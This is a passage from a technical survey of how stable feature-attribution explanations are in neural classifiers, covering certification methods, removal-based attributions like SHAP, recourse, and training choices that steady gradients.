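4. Certify the pixel's label if the count shows, with 99.9% confidence, that the label's true share of the vote exceeds a threshold $\tau$, such as 75%. Otherwise, abstain.

The certified labels then hold for every alteration of the image whose Euclidean length is below

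$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius $R$ is 0.10. Anani and colleagues also tested radii of 0.17 and 0.22, which require stronger noise.

The guarantee applies to the majority vote. If somebody alters the image by less than $R$, more than half of the noisy copies of the altered image will still give a certified pixel the same label. The majority may shrink, so a new run could abstain. The guarantee does not cover the ordinary map, which is computed once without noise, or the sizes of the attributions.

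A radius of 0.10 is also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows a change of 25 grey levels in one colour value, or of one level in each of about 650 of the 150,528 values in a typical image. Ghorbani and colleagues allowed an attacker to change every value by 8 levels, which amounts to a change of length 12, about 120 times the radius.

Anani and colleagues applied the procedure to 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. For attributions to input pixels, the procedure could certify almost no pixels under gradient × input or integrated gradients. The researchers blame these methods' dependence on the size of the input values. But the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, which don't multiply by the input, also scored close to zero, so the gradient's own instability is enough to explain most of the failure. Multiplying by the input may still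 make the results slightly worse, since the plain gradient's maps contained some certified important pixels, while the maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients contained hardly any.

RISE and LRP gave the best results. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and scores each pixel by the network's average output when that pixel is visible. Certifying one image with RISE takes 600,000 runs of the network, because each of 100 noisy copies needs 6,000 masks. The LRP version passed on only positive contributions through the convolutional layers, so its results don't apply to basic LRP, which nearly equals gradient × input in these networks.

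The number of samples also limits how strict the certificate can be. When Anani and colleagues raised $\tau$ to 0.95, the share of certified pixels fell to zero for every method. With 100 copies, even a unanimous vote can't establish with 99.9% confidence that the true share exceeds 95%, because a label with a share of exactly 95% would win all 100 votes 0.6% of the time, which is more than the 0.1% allowed.

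A certified map can still be wrong. Anani and colleagues also computed attributions for the last layer that keeps the image's spatial layout, and enlarged them to image size. In the convolutional networks, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation then had the highest share of certified pixels, but their maps were nearly constant grid patterns. In a test with four pictures of different classes arranged in a square, these maps located the right picture no better than chance. Blanking the certified pixels still made the network's confidence fall steeply, probably because the grid pattern itself disrupts the image. A user who checked only stability and the effect of deleting pixels might therefore have accepted these maps.

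*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) introduces multiplicative smoothing, which certifies the prediction instead of the attribution map. Here an explanation is a set of selected features, such as the quarter with the highest SHAP scores. The explanation is stable if adding some other features to the selected ones does not change the classifier's label.

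To get a guarantee, Xue and colleagues replace the classifier's output with its average over many random masks. Each mask keeps any given feature with probability $\lambda$ and sets it to zero otherwise. Revealing one more feature can then change a class probability by at most $\lambda$, because the feature makes no difference under the masks that hide it. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest class probabilities on the selected features, the label stays the same when anyone adds up to

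$$r = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2\lambda}$$

further features. A similar formula covers removing unselected features from the full input. Xue and colleagues divided each image into 64 patches. With $\lambda = 1/8$ and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, $r$ is 2.8, so the guarantee covers any two extra patches. Even complete confidence would give only four. With $\lambda$ above ½, the guarantee doesn't cover a single patch.

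This method changes the model somewhat, because the averaged classifier must also make the predictions. Xue and colleagues also fine-tuned their classifiers on masked inputs. Accuracy fell as $\lambda$ decreased, more for ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, than for transformers. The certificates are conservative. When Xue and colleagues searched for patches that would change the label, they found that explanations often stayed stable for additions of up to half the image.

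The guarantee doesn't cover pixel noise. A slightly noisy copy of the image could produce a completely different selection of features, even if both selections are stable in this sense. A stable explanation can also be uninformative, since selecting every feature is always stable. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) replaces the strict guarantee with a probability that the prediction holds, which requires much less smoothing and loses less accuracy. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) provides certified attributions for classifiers that already average over random subsets of features, and reuses the computations those classifiers make.

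### Removing features

Occlusion, LIME, SHAP and RISE measure how the model's output changes when features are removed, without using the gradient. The user has to choose what replaces a removed feature: a fixed baseline value, values drawn from other examples, or values that fit the remaining features.

The kink example shows why this can help. The table gives the attributions of $a$ and $b$ for a baseline of zero. The SHAP values are exact, not estimated from samples.

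| Method | At (1.01, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.01) | Sum (output is 4.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (3.03, 0.99) | (0.99, 3.03) | 4.02 |
| SmoothGrad × input, σ = 0.1 | (2.13, 1.87) | (1.87, 2.13) | 4.00 |
| Occlusion | (1.05, 0.99) | (0.99, 1.05) | 2.04 |
| SHAP | (2.04, 1.98) | (1.98, 2.04) | 4.02 |

SHAP's attributions change by only 0.06 and still add up to the output. Like gradient × input, SHAP measures each feature's contribution, so a user can get a stable explanation and still read the attributions as contributions. Occlusion is equally stable here, but its attributions add up to only half of the output, because when either feature is removed alone, the other half of the function determines the output.

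Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved that this stability is general. Suppose the model's output changes at most $L$ times as fast as its input. Hiding features behind a fixed baseline doesn't raise that rate, so when the input moves by $\delta$, each prediction with missing features changes by at most $L\|\delta\|$. An attribution is an average of differences between two such predictions and changes by at most twice as much. Combining $d$ features gives

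$$\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\| \le 2\sqrt{d}\,L\,\|\delta\|$$

for occlusion and SHAP, and half of that for RISE.

The corresponding limits for gradient explanations hold only if the gradient changes slowly. In a ReLU network the output is continuous but the gradient jumps, so there is a finite limit on how fast removal-based explanations can change, but none for gradient explanations. Between the two inputs in the table, gradient × input changes about 100 times as much as the input does, while SHAP changes 3 times as much. SHAP's ratio stays at 3 however close the inputs are.

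For a colour photograph with 150,528 values, though, the factor $2\sqrt{d}$ is 776, and Lin and colleagues say their limits are often far too cautious. If the model's output is very sensitive, the theorem gives only a weak guarantee. Changes that reflect real contributions also remain. In a linear model, SHAP with a zero baseline equals gradient × input, so a small perturbation can still swap the ranking of two features with nearly equal contributions. However, SHAP values stay the same when the unit or encoding changes, as long as the user converts the baseline along with the data.

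Replacing removed features with values that fit the remaining ones keeps the inputs realistic. This makes it harder for a model's owner to hide the model's reliance on a sensitive feature by changing how it behaves on unrealistic inputs. But the replacement values can change abruptly when the remaining features change slightly. Lin and colleagues' limit is therefore higher with this method, and it exists only if the replacement values depend smoothly on the remaining features.

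LIME's stability depends on whether it sorts each feature into bins before fitting its simple model, as the usual version for tabular data does. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, note that with binning, two almost identical inputs on either side of a bin's edge can get completely different explanations, however smooth the model being explained is. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves that LIME without bins gives the same explanation as SmoothGrad when it fits a linear model to outputs at copies of the input with normally distributed noise added, provided both methods use enough copies. This version of LIME needs only the model's outputs, but the number of copies it requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

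The theoretical limits don't predict which method is most stable in practice. RISE's limit is half of SHAP's, yet Khan and colleagues found RISE consistently less stable than SHAP and CXPlain, another method that removes one feature at a time. Anani and colleagues, however, found RISE the most stable of their 12 methods. The two studies may disagree because they measured stability differently. RISE's scores are average outputs, so they all rise or fall together when the output does. This shared change affects the distances between attributions that Khan and colleagues measured, but not the pixel rankings that Anani and colleagues used.

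Removal-based methods did well on one other test. When Lin and colleagues randomised the weights of a network that rates wine, removal-based explanations lost their similarity to the originals faster than integrated gradients and gradient × input did.

Computing exact SHAP values takes about a million runs of the model for 20 features and is infeasible for 64 image patches. Software therefore samples subsets of the inputs, which adds random error. This may be why some of these methods looked unstable in the earlier measurements on digits, even though theory suggests they should be stable. For a credit model with 20 inputs, an exact or nearly exact calculation is feasible, and SHAP is probably a better choice than gradient × input.

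### Explanations that guide people to a different outcome

A rejected loan applicant may want to know what to change to get approved. The literature calls this recourse. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no attribution method can always provide recourse and also be robust. Robust here means continuous, so as two inputs approach each other, their explanations do too.

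They count an attribution as providing recourse if it points from the person's current features towards some input that she can reach and that would benefit her enough. The length of the attribution doesn't matter, and any such direction will do. If no reachable input would help, the attribution may be anything. The theorem has these conditions:

- The person can move her features by at most a distance $\delta$. She may be free to change all of them, only a limited number, or only in certain directions.
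- Her benefit depends only on the model's output before and after the change.
- For some pair of outputs, moving from one to the other benefits her enough, while staying at the first does not.
- The possible inputs include a straight line segment longer than $\delta$ along which she may move freely.

Under these conditions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both continuous and able to provide recourse wherever recourse exists.

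Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the proof with $f(x) = x^2$. Suppose the person can move by up to 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 0.5. Moving left works if $x \le 0.25$, and moving right works if $x \ge -0.25$, so the attribution must be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it indicates no direction even though moving either way would work.

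SmoothGrad gives $2x$ here at every noise level, so it is continuous and fails at exactly $x = 0$. Gradient × input gives $2x^2$, which is positive on both sides of zero. At $x = -1$ it assigns the feature a contribution of +2, and a person who took this as advice to increase $x$ would lower her score. Gradient × input can fail to provide recourse even far from $x = 0$, where the theorem causes problems.

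The theorem doesn't cover every model. An arrow to the nearest acceptable input changes continuously with the input and provides recourse when the person wants a particular decision, with no other constraints, and the acceptable inputs form a convex set. A set is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but adding one squared feature can be enough to break it, so Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict between continuity and recourse to arise in most models that people use.

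Fokkema and colleagues' result is less damaging than their paper's title suggests. Suppose the smallest change that would get one applicant a loan is repaying a debt, while for an almost identical applicant it is asking for a smaller amount. Their explanations differ sharply, but both pieces of advice work. Fokkema and colleagues therefore put recourse ahead of robustness when the two conflict. They also suggest giving people a set of possible changes instead of a single one. A lender that listed both changes could give the two applicants nearly the same explanation.

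## Training models whose explanations are more stable

A developer who controls training can change the network instead of the explanation method. If curvature causes the fragility, a network with less curvature should have more stable explanations under every method that uses its gradient, whether or not the method multiplies the gradient by the input.

### Three ways to get a smoother network

Adversarial training was designed to keep predictions correct when someone deliberately makes small changes to the input. At each step, the training program searches for the small change to each image that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images. This tends to make explanations more stable too, because a network whose output changes little near the training images usually has small gradients there.

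Another approach adds a penalty to the training error. In 2019 Jiefeng Chen and colleagues penalised the change in integrated gradients between an image and an altered copy. Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, instead trained the gradient for the correct label to resemble the image, and the gradient for the highest-scoring wrong label to differ from it. An altered image is almost the same as the original, so if the gradient resembles both, it can't have changed much. When CIFAR-10 images were attacked, about 93% of the top pixels under integrated gradients stayed the same with this method, compared with 69% with adversarial training and 40% with ordinary training.

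The gradient is still a correct derivative of the new network, but because the training rule required a map that looks like the bird, such a map is no longer much evidence that the network learned from the data to rely on the bird.

Wang and colleagues penalised curvature more directly, through the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which limits how fast the gradient can change. The exact Hessian of a ReLU network's scores is zero away from the kinks, so they used the approximation $J^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)J$, where $J$ holds the gradients of the class scores and $p$ the class probabilities. This captures the curvature from converting scores to probabilities, but not the kinks. On CIFAR-10, their penalty stabilised explanations about as well as adversarial training. The penalty from Chen and colleagues stabilised them most, but also lowered accuracy and lengthened training the most.

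Mehrpanah and colleagues (2026) argue that a developer can get much of the benefit from the learning rate alone, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and its error is $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. A step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta h$, which brings it closer to the minimum only if $h < 2/\eta$. Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 lowers this limit on the curvature from 400 to 4, so training with a large rate can't settle in a sharply curved minimum.

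That is curvature with respect to the weights, whereas explanations depend on the inputs. The network's first layer connects the two. It computes $Wx$, and if $s$ is the output's sensitivity to each entry of $Wx$, the gradient with respect to the input is $W^\top s$ and the gradient with respect to the weights is $s x^\top$. Hence

$$\|\nabla_x f\| \;\le\; \|W\|\,\|s\| \;=\; \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W f\|$$

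An output that is insensitive to the first-layer weights is also insensitive to the input, unless those weights are large. Mehrpanah and colleagues use a version of this relationship that covers all layers to prove that a larger learning rate lowers input curvature on average. The proof assumes that the learning rate is constant, that training is close to convergence, and that a ratio like $\|x\|/\|W\|$, summed over the layers, doesn't fall as the learning rate rises.

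The theorem concerns the absolute size of the curvature, but a heatmap depends on the gradient's direction. Halving all of a network's scores would halve each score's gradient and Hessian but leave the heatmap just as fragile. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the proof.

### Comparing the training methods

Mehrpanah and colleagues scored each network by the worst-case change in the direction of its explanation $e(x)$:

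$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\left\|\frac{e(x)}{\|e(x)\|}-\frac{e(x+\delta)}{\|e(x+\delta)\|}\right\| \;-\; \gamma\,\|\ell(x)-\ell(x+\delta)\|$$

Here $\ell$ is the list of class log-probabilities, and the small constant $\gamma = 0.0001$ steers the search away from perturbations that change the output. The main part of the score equals $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two explanations, so it is 0 if the direction stays the same and 2 if it reverses. Because both explanations have length one, the score allows a fair comparison between the gradient and gradient × input.

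They trained ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives accuracy and the average score for the plain gradient. Lower scores are better.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 score | ViT accuracy | ViT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
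| Curvature penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Smoother activations from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smoother activations after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

Sharpness-aware training searches for weights where the error stays low even if the weights change slightly. The curvature penalty actually penalizes the squared length of the input gradient, and it made training take about four times as long. The large learning rate added no training time.

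For ResNet-50, a score of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees and a score of 0.10 to about 6 degrees. The scores for ordinary training had a standard deviation of 0.54, so some maps turned much further than average and others hardly moved. The ViT's score was already low, so it had less room to improve.

Replacing ResNet-50's activations after training made its explanations perfectly stable, but the altered network was no more accurate than guessing among ten classes. With β-smoothing, the original network would still make the predictions, but the explanations would come from the altered one. The replacement used $\beta = 1$, close to the value Dombrowski and colleagues favoured, so users should check the smoothed network's accuracy before trusting its explanations.

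The large learning rate did best overall, but the comparison favours it. The ordinary ResNet-50 used a rate of only 0.005, and raising it to 0.5 improved the score and increased accuracy by six percentage points. A developer who tunes the learning rate for accuracy may therefore already have much of the benefit. All the other methods also used the low rate, and the adversarial training was very mild, with perturbations limited to 0.0001. Stronger adversarial training might have lowered the score further, though it would probably have reduced accuracy somewhat.

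A single large learning rate made training unstable in the ViT's final classification layer, so Mehrpanah and colleagues used a rate of 0.01 for that layer and 0.1 for the rest of the network.

The gains were less consistent on two datasets of smaller images. On CIFAR-10, the large rate lowered the gradient's score from 0.35 to 0.24 for a ResNet-18, while adversarial training lowered it to 0.18. A small ViT improved from 0.29 to 0.15. On STL-10, which has few labelled images, a ResNet-34 improved from 0.27 to 0.16, but a small ViT only improved from 0.69 to 0.65.

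### The input multiplier under the same attack

Mehrpanah and colleagues also attacked other explanation methods, providing recent evidence on whether the input multiplier matters. These are the scores for the ordinarily trained networks.

| Network and data | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Imagenette | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
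| ViT-B/16, Imagenette | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-34, STL-10 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Small ViT, STL-10 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Small ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

In five of the six networks, multiplying by the input changed the score by at most 0.01. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT scored lower than the plain gradient in every network, which is further evidence that the multiplier is not the main source of fragility.

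Splitting the change in the explanation into a gradient term and a multiplier term predicts these near ties. The attack could add a perturbation of length up to 1 to the image, after preprocessing that gives pixel values a standard deviation of one. An Imagenette image then has a length of about 388 and a CIFAR-10 image about 55, so an evenly spread perturbation changes each value by roughly 0.3% or 2% of its typical size. The multiplier term is about the same percentage of the explanation's size, while the gradient can change direction much more.

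The perturbations were also much smaller than in the early attacks. If a pixel's standard deviation is about a quarter of its range, the perturbation limit is about a fiftieth of what Ghorbani and colleagues allowed on images of the same size. Some of the gradients still changed direction substantially.

The ordinarily trained ResNet-50 is the exception, with 0.61 for the gradient and 0.12 for gradient × input. This gap doesn't mean that multiplying by the input protects an explanation. In a separate test with random perturbations, the same network scored 0.23 for the gradient and 0.25 for gradient × input. Unless those perturbations were larger than the attack's, random noise changed gradient × input more than the attack did, so 0.12 isn't the worst case.

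The attack may well have been too weak. It took ten steps and followed the second derivatives of the log-probability. In a ReLU network, these derivatives come only from converting logits to probabilities, as in the approximation that Wang and colleagues used, so they provided no information about nearby kinks. The low scores for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT could therefore partly reflect how hard these methods are to attack.

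Under random noise, gradient × input scored 0.01 to 0.04 higher (worse) than the gradient on ResNet-50 for all seven kinds of training. This small worsening from the multiplier is similar to the 10% that Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured on an image model. On the ViT, the two methods differed by at most 0.01.

The next table shows how training changed the attack scores for ResNet-50.

| Training | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
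|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Adversarial | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Sharpness-aware | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Curvature penalty | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Large learning rate | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Adversarial training, the curvature penalty and the large learning rate helped all four methods, as expected if the methods share a cause of fragility. The pattern didn't hold on CIFAR-10, where the large learning rate improved the ResNet-18's gradient and gradient × input but made integrated gradients and DeepLIFT worse, raising their scores from 0.11 to 0.14 and from 0.06 to 0.13. A developer who plans to use integrated gradients or DeepLIFT should measure that method's stability directly instead of relying on results for the gradient.

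### Why attention weights don't benefit

Some people explain a transformer by its attention weights. The softmax function turns raw scores, one for each token or image patch, into positive weights that add up to one. The stability of these weights depends on how evenly an attention layer spreads them, which Mehrpanah and colleagues measure by entropy. Entropy is highest when all the weights are equal. Weights that must stay nearly equal can't change much, but a layer that can put almost all its weight on one patch can also move that weight to another.

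A large learning rate tends to increase the scale of the raw scores, which makes the attention weights more uneven. For example, if a perturbation moves the difference between two patches' scores from 0.1 to −0.1, the weight of the first patch falls from 0.52 to 0.48. If the scores are 20 times as large, it falls from 0.88 to 0.12. A large learning rate can therefore make the attention weights more fragile even as it smooths the gradient.

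On Imagenette, the large rate raised the score from 0.03 to 0.11 for attention averaged across layers, and from 0.12 to 0.35 for attention rollout, which traces the weights through successive layers. Adversarial training lowered both scores slightly. But the ordinary network's average entropy was already 5.26 out of a possible 5.27, so its attention was almost uniform. Its weights were stable largely because they gave little indication of which patches mattered.

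The theory only puts an upper limit on how far the weights can move. That limit rises as the minimum entropy falls, but the actual movement can be much smaller. On CIFAR-10, the large rate improved the averaged attention score from 0.59 to 0.34, even with softmax.

Mehrpanah and colleagues also tried an attention layer whose weights don't have to sum to one. On Imagenette, the large rate then lowered the rollout score from 0.29 to 0.17 and left the averaged attention score at 0.09, but the score for a method that combines attention with gradients worsened from 0.73 to 1.01. The improvement also depended on the GELU activation function. A developer who changes the attention layer can't reuse the weights of an existing transformer.

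### Whether the steadier gradients are more informative

A stable explanation is only useful if it highlights what the network uses. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether gradients do this by ranking each image's pixels by the size of their gradients. They made two copies of the dataset, one with only the top-ranked pixels and one with only the bottom-ranked, then trained a new network on each. If large gradients mark the useful pixels, the network trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

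For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the opposite happened whenever the copies kept less than 40% of the pixels. For adversarially trained networks, the top-ranked pixels were more useful, and the gap widened as the training allowed larger perturbations. However, retraining shows which pixels carry information about the label, and these may not be the pixels the original network used.

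Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew which part of each image was informative. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and an uninformative square pattern in the other, with the positions chosen at random. Blanking the pattern almost never changed a prediction, so the networks relied on the digit. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both halves, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always in the top half, the ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted only that half.

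Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient highlights places where useful features appear in other images. They also proved that it can happen in a very wide network with one hidden layer. In their simplified data, a single signal appears in one of several possible positions, and the gradient is equally large at all of them.

This gradient correctly measures sensitivity, because a signal appearing at any of those positions would change the output, but it doesn't identify the signal in the given image. Multiplying by the input would solve this problem in the noise-free version of the data, where the empty positions contain zeros. It would help less with the digits, because the uninformative pattern also has bright lines. Multiplying by the input can therefore make an explanation more specific to one input, but it does little for stability.

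*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) gives a geometric reason why adversarial training helps. The features that matter for a classification are those that would move the image across the nearest decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. The gradient at the boundary points across it. If the gradient changes little between the image and the boundary, the gradient at the image is a good substitute for the gradient at the boundary.

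They also measured how much of the attribution fell inside a box drawn around the object in 1,500 ImageNet images. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the share was 0.47 for the gradient, 0.46 for gradient × input and 0.50 for integrated gradients. Adversarial training raised these shares to 0.60, 0.63 and 0.65, a much larger change than multiplying the gradient by the input made. They acknowledge that a box is only a rough guide to what a network uses, because some boxes miss relevant objects or include a lot of background.

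Adversarial training can improve some measures of stability while worsening others. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* compares ordinary and adversarially trained networks on three image datasets. Adversarial training made the maps more similar under random noise, but it worsened output-relative stability for both the gradient and integrated gradients on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the gradient's value worsened from 2.33 to 2.55.

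Some of this decline probably arises because the measure divides by the change in the network's scores, which adversarial training reduces. If training halves that change and reduces the change in the explanation by a third, the ratio rises by a third even though the explanation is steadier. The measure also divides each attribution's change by its original value, which inflates the result for maps with many values near zero, and adversarial training produces more such maps.

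To remedy this, the paper slightly blurs the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training. This improved output-relative stability, although in the main results stability was still somewhat worse than after ordinary training. In a study of 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, 58% found the resulting explanations easiest to understand, compared with 27% for those from adversarial training alone and 15% for those from ordinary training.

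The students also trusted the predictions more when they came with the cleaner maps, giving an average rating of 3.14 out of 5 for the blurred network and 2.02 for the ordinary one. But the ordinary network was more accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, at 90.9% against 80.8%. A developer who adopts robust training for its explanations may therefore get a less accurate model that people trust more.

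### Limits of retraining

It isn't clear how well these results apply to large models. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch on ten-class datasets and stopped when the training error reached a set level, to make the comparison fair. With ordinary training, their ResNet-50 reached 77% accuracy on Imagenette, while a ResNet-18 in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reached 96%. Their networks were therefore less fully trained than most deployed networks, and curvature may behave differently later in training.

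The argument about learning rates also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that it may not hold for adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight separately. Developers train most large transformers with such optimisers, and usually fine-tune an existing model for a new task. No one has tested whether a larger learning rate would make explanations more stable in that setting.

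Retraining doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model. A hospital that bought a classifier usually can't retrain it, and an auditor has to examine the model that the company used. Even a bank that can retrain its credit model still has to explain last year's rejections with last year's model, because the new one may rely on different features.
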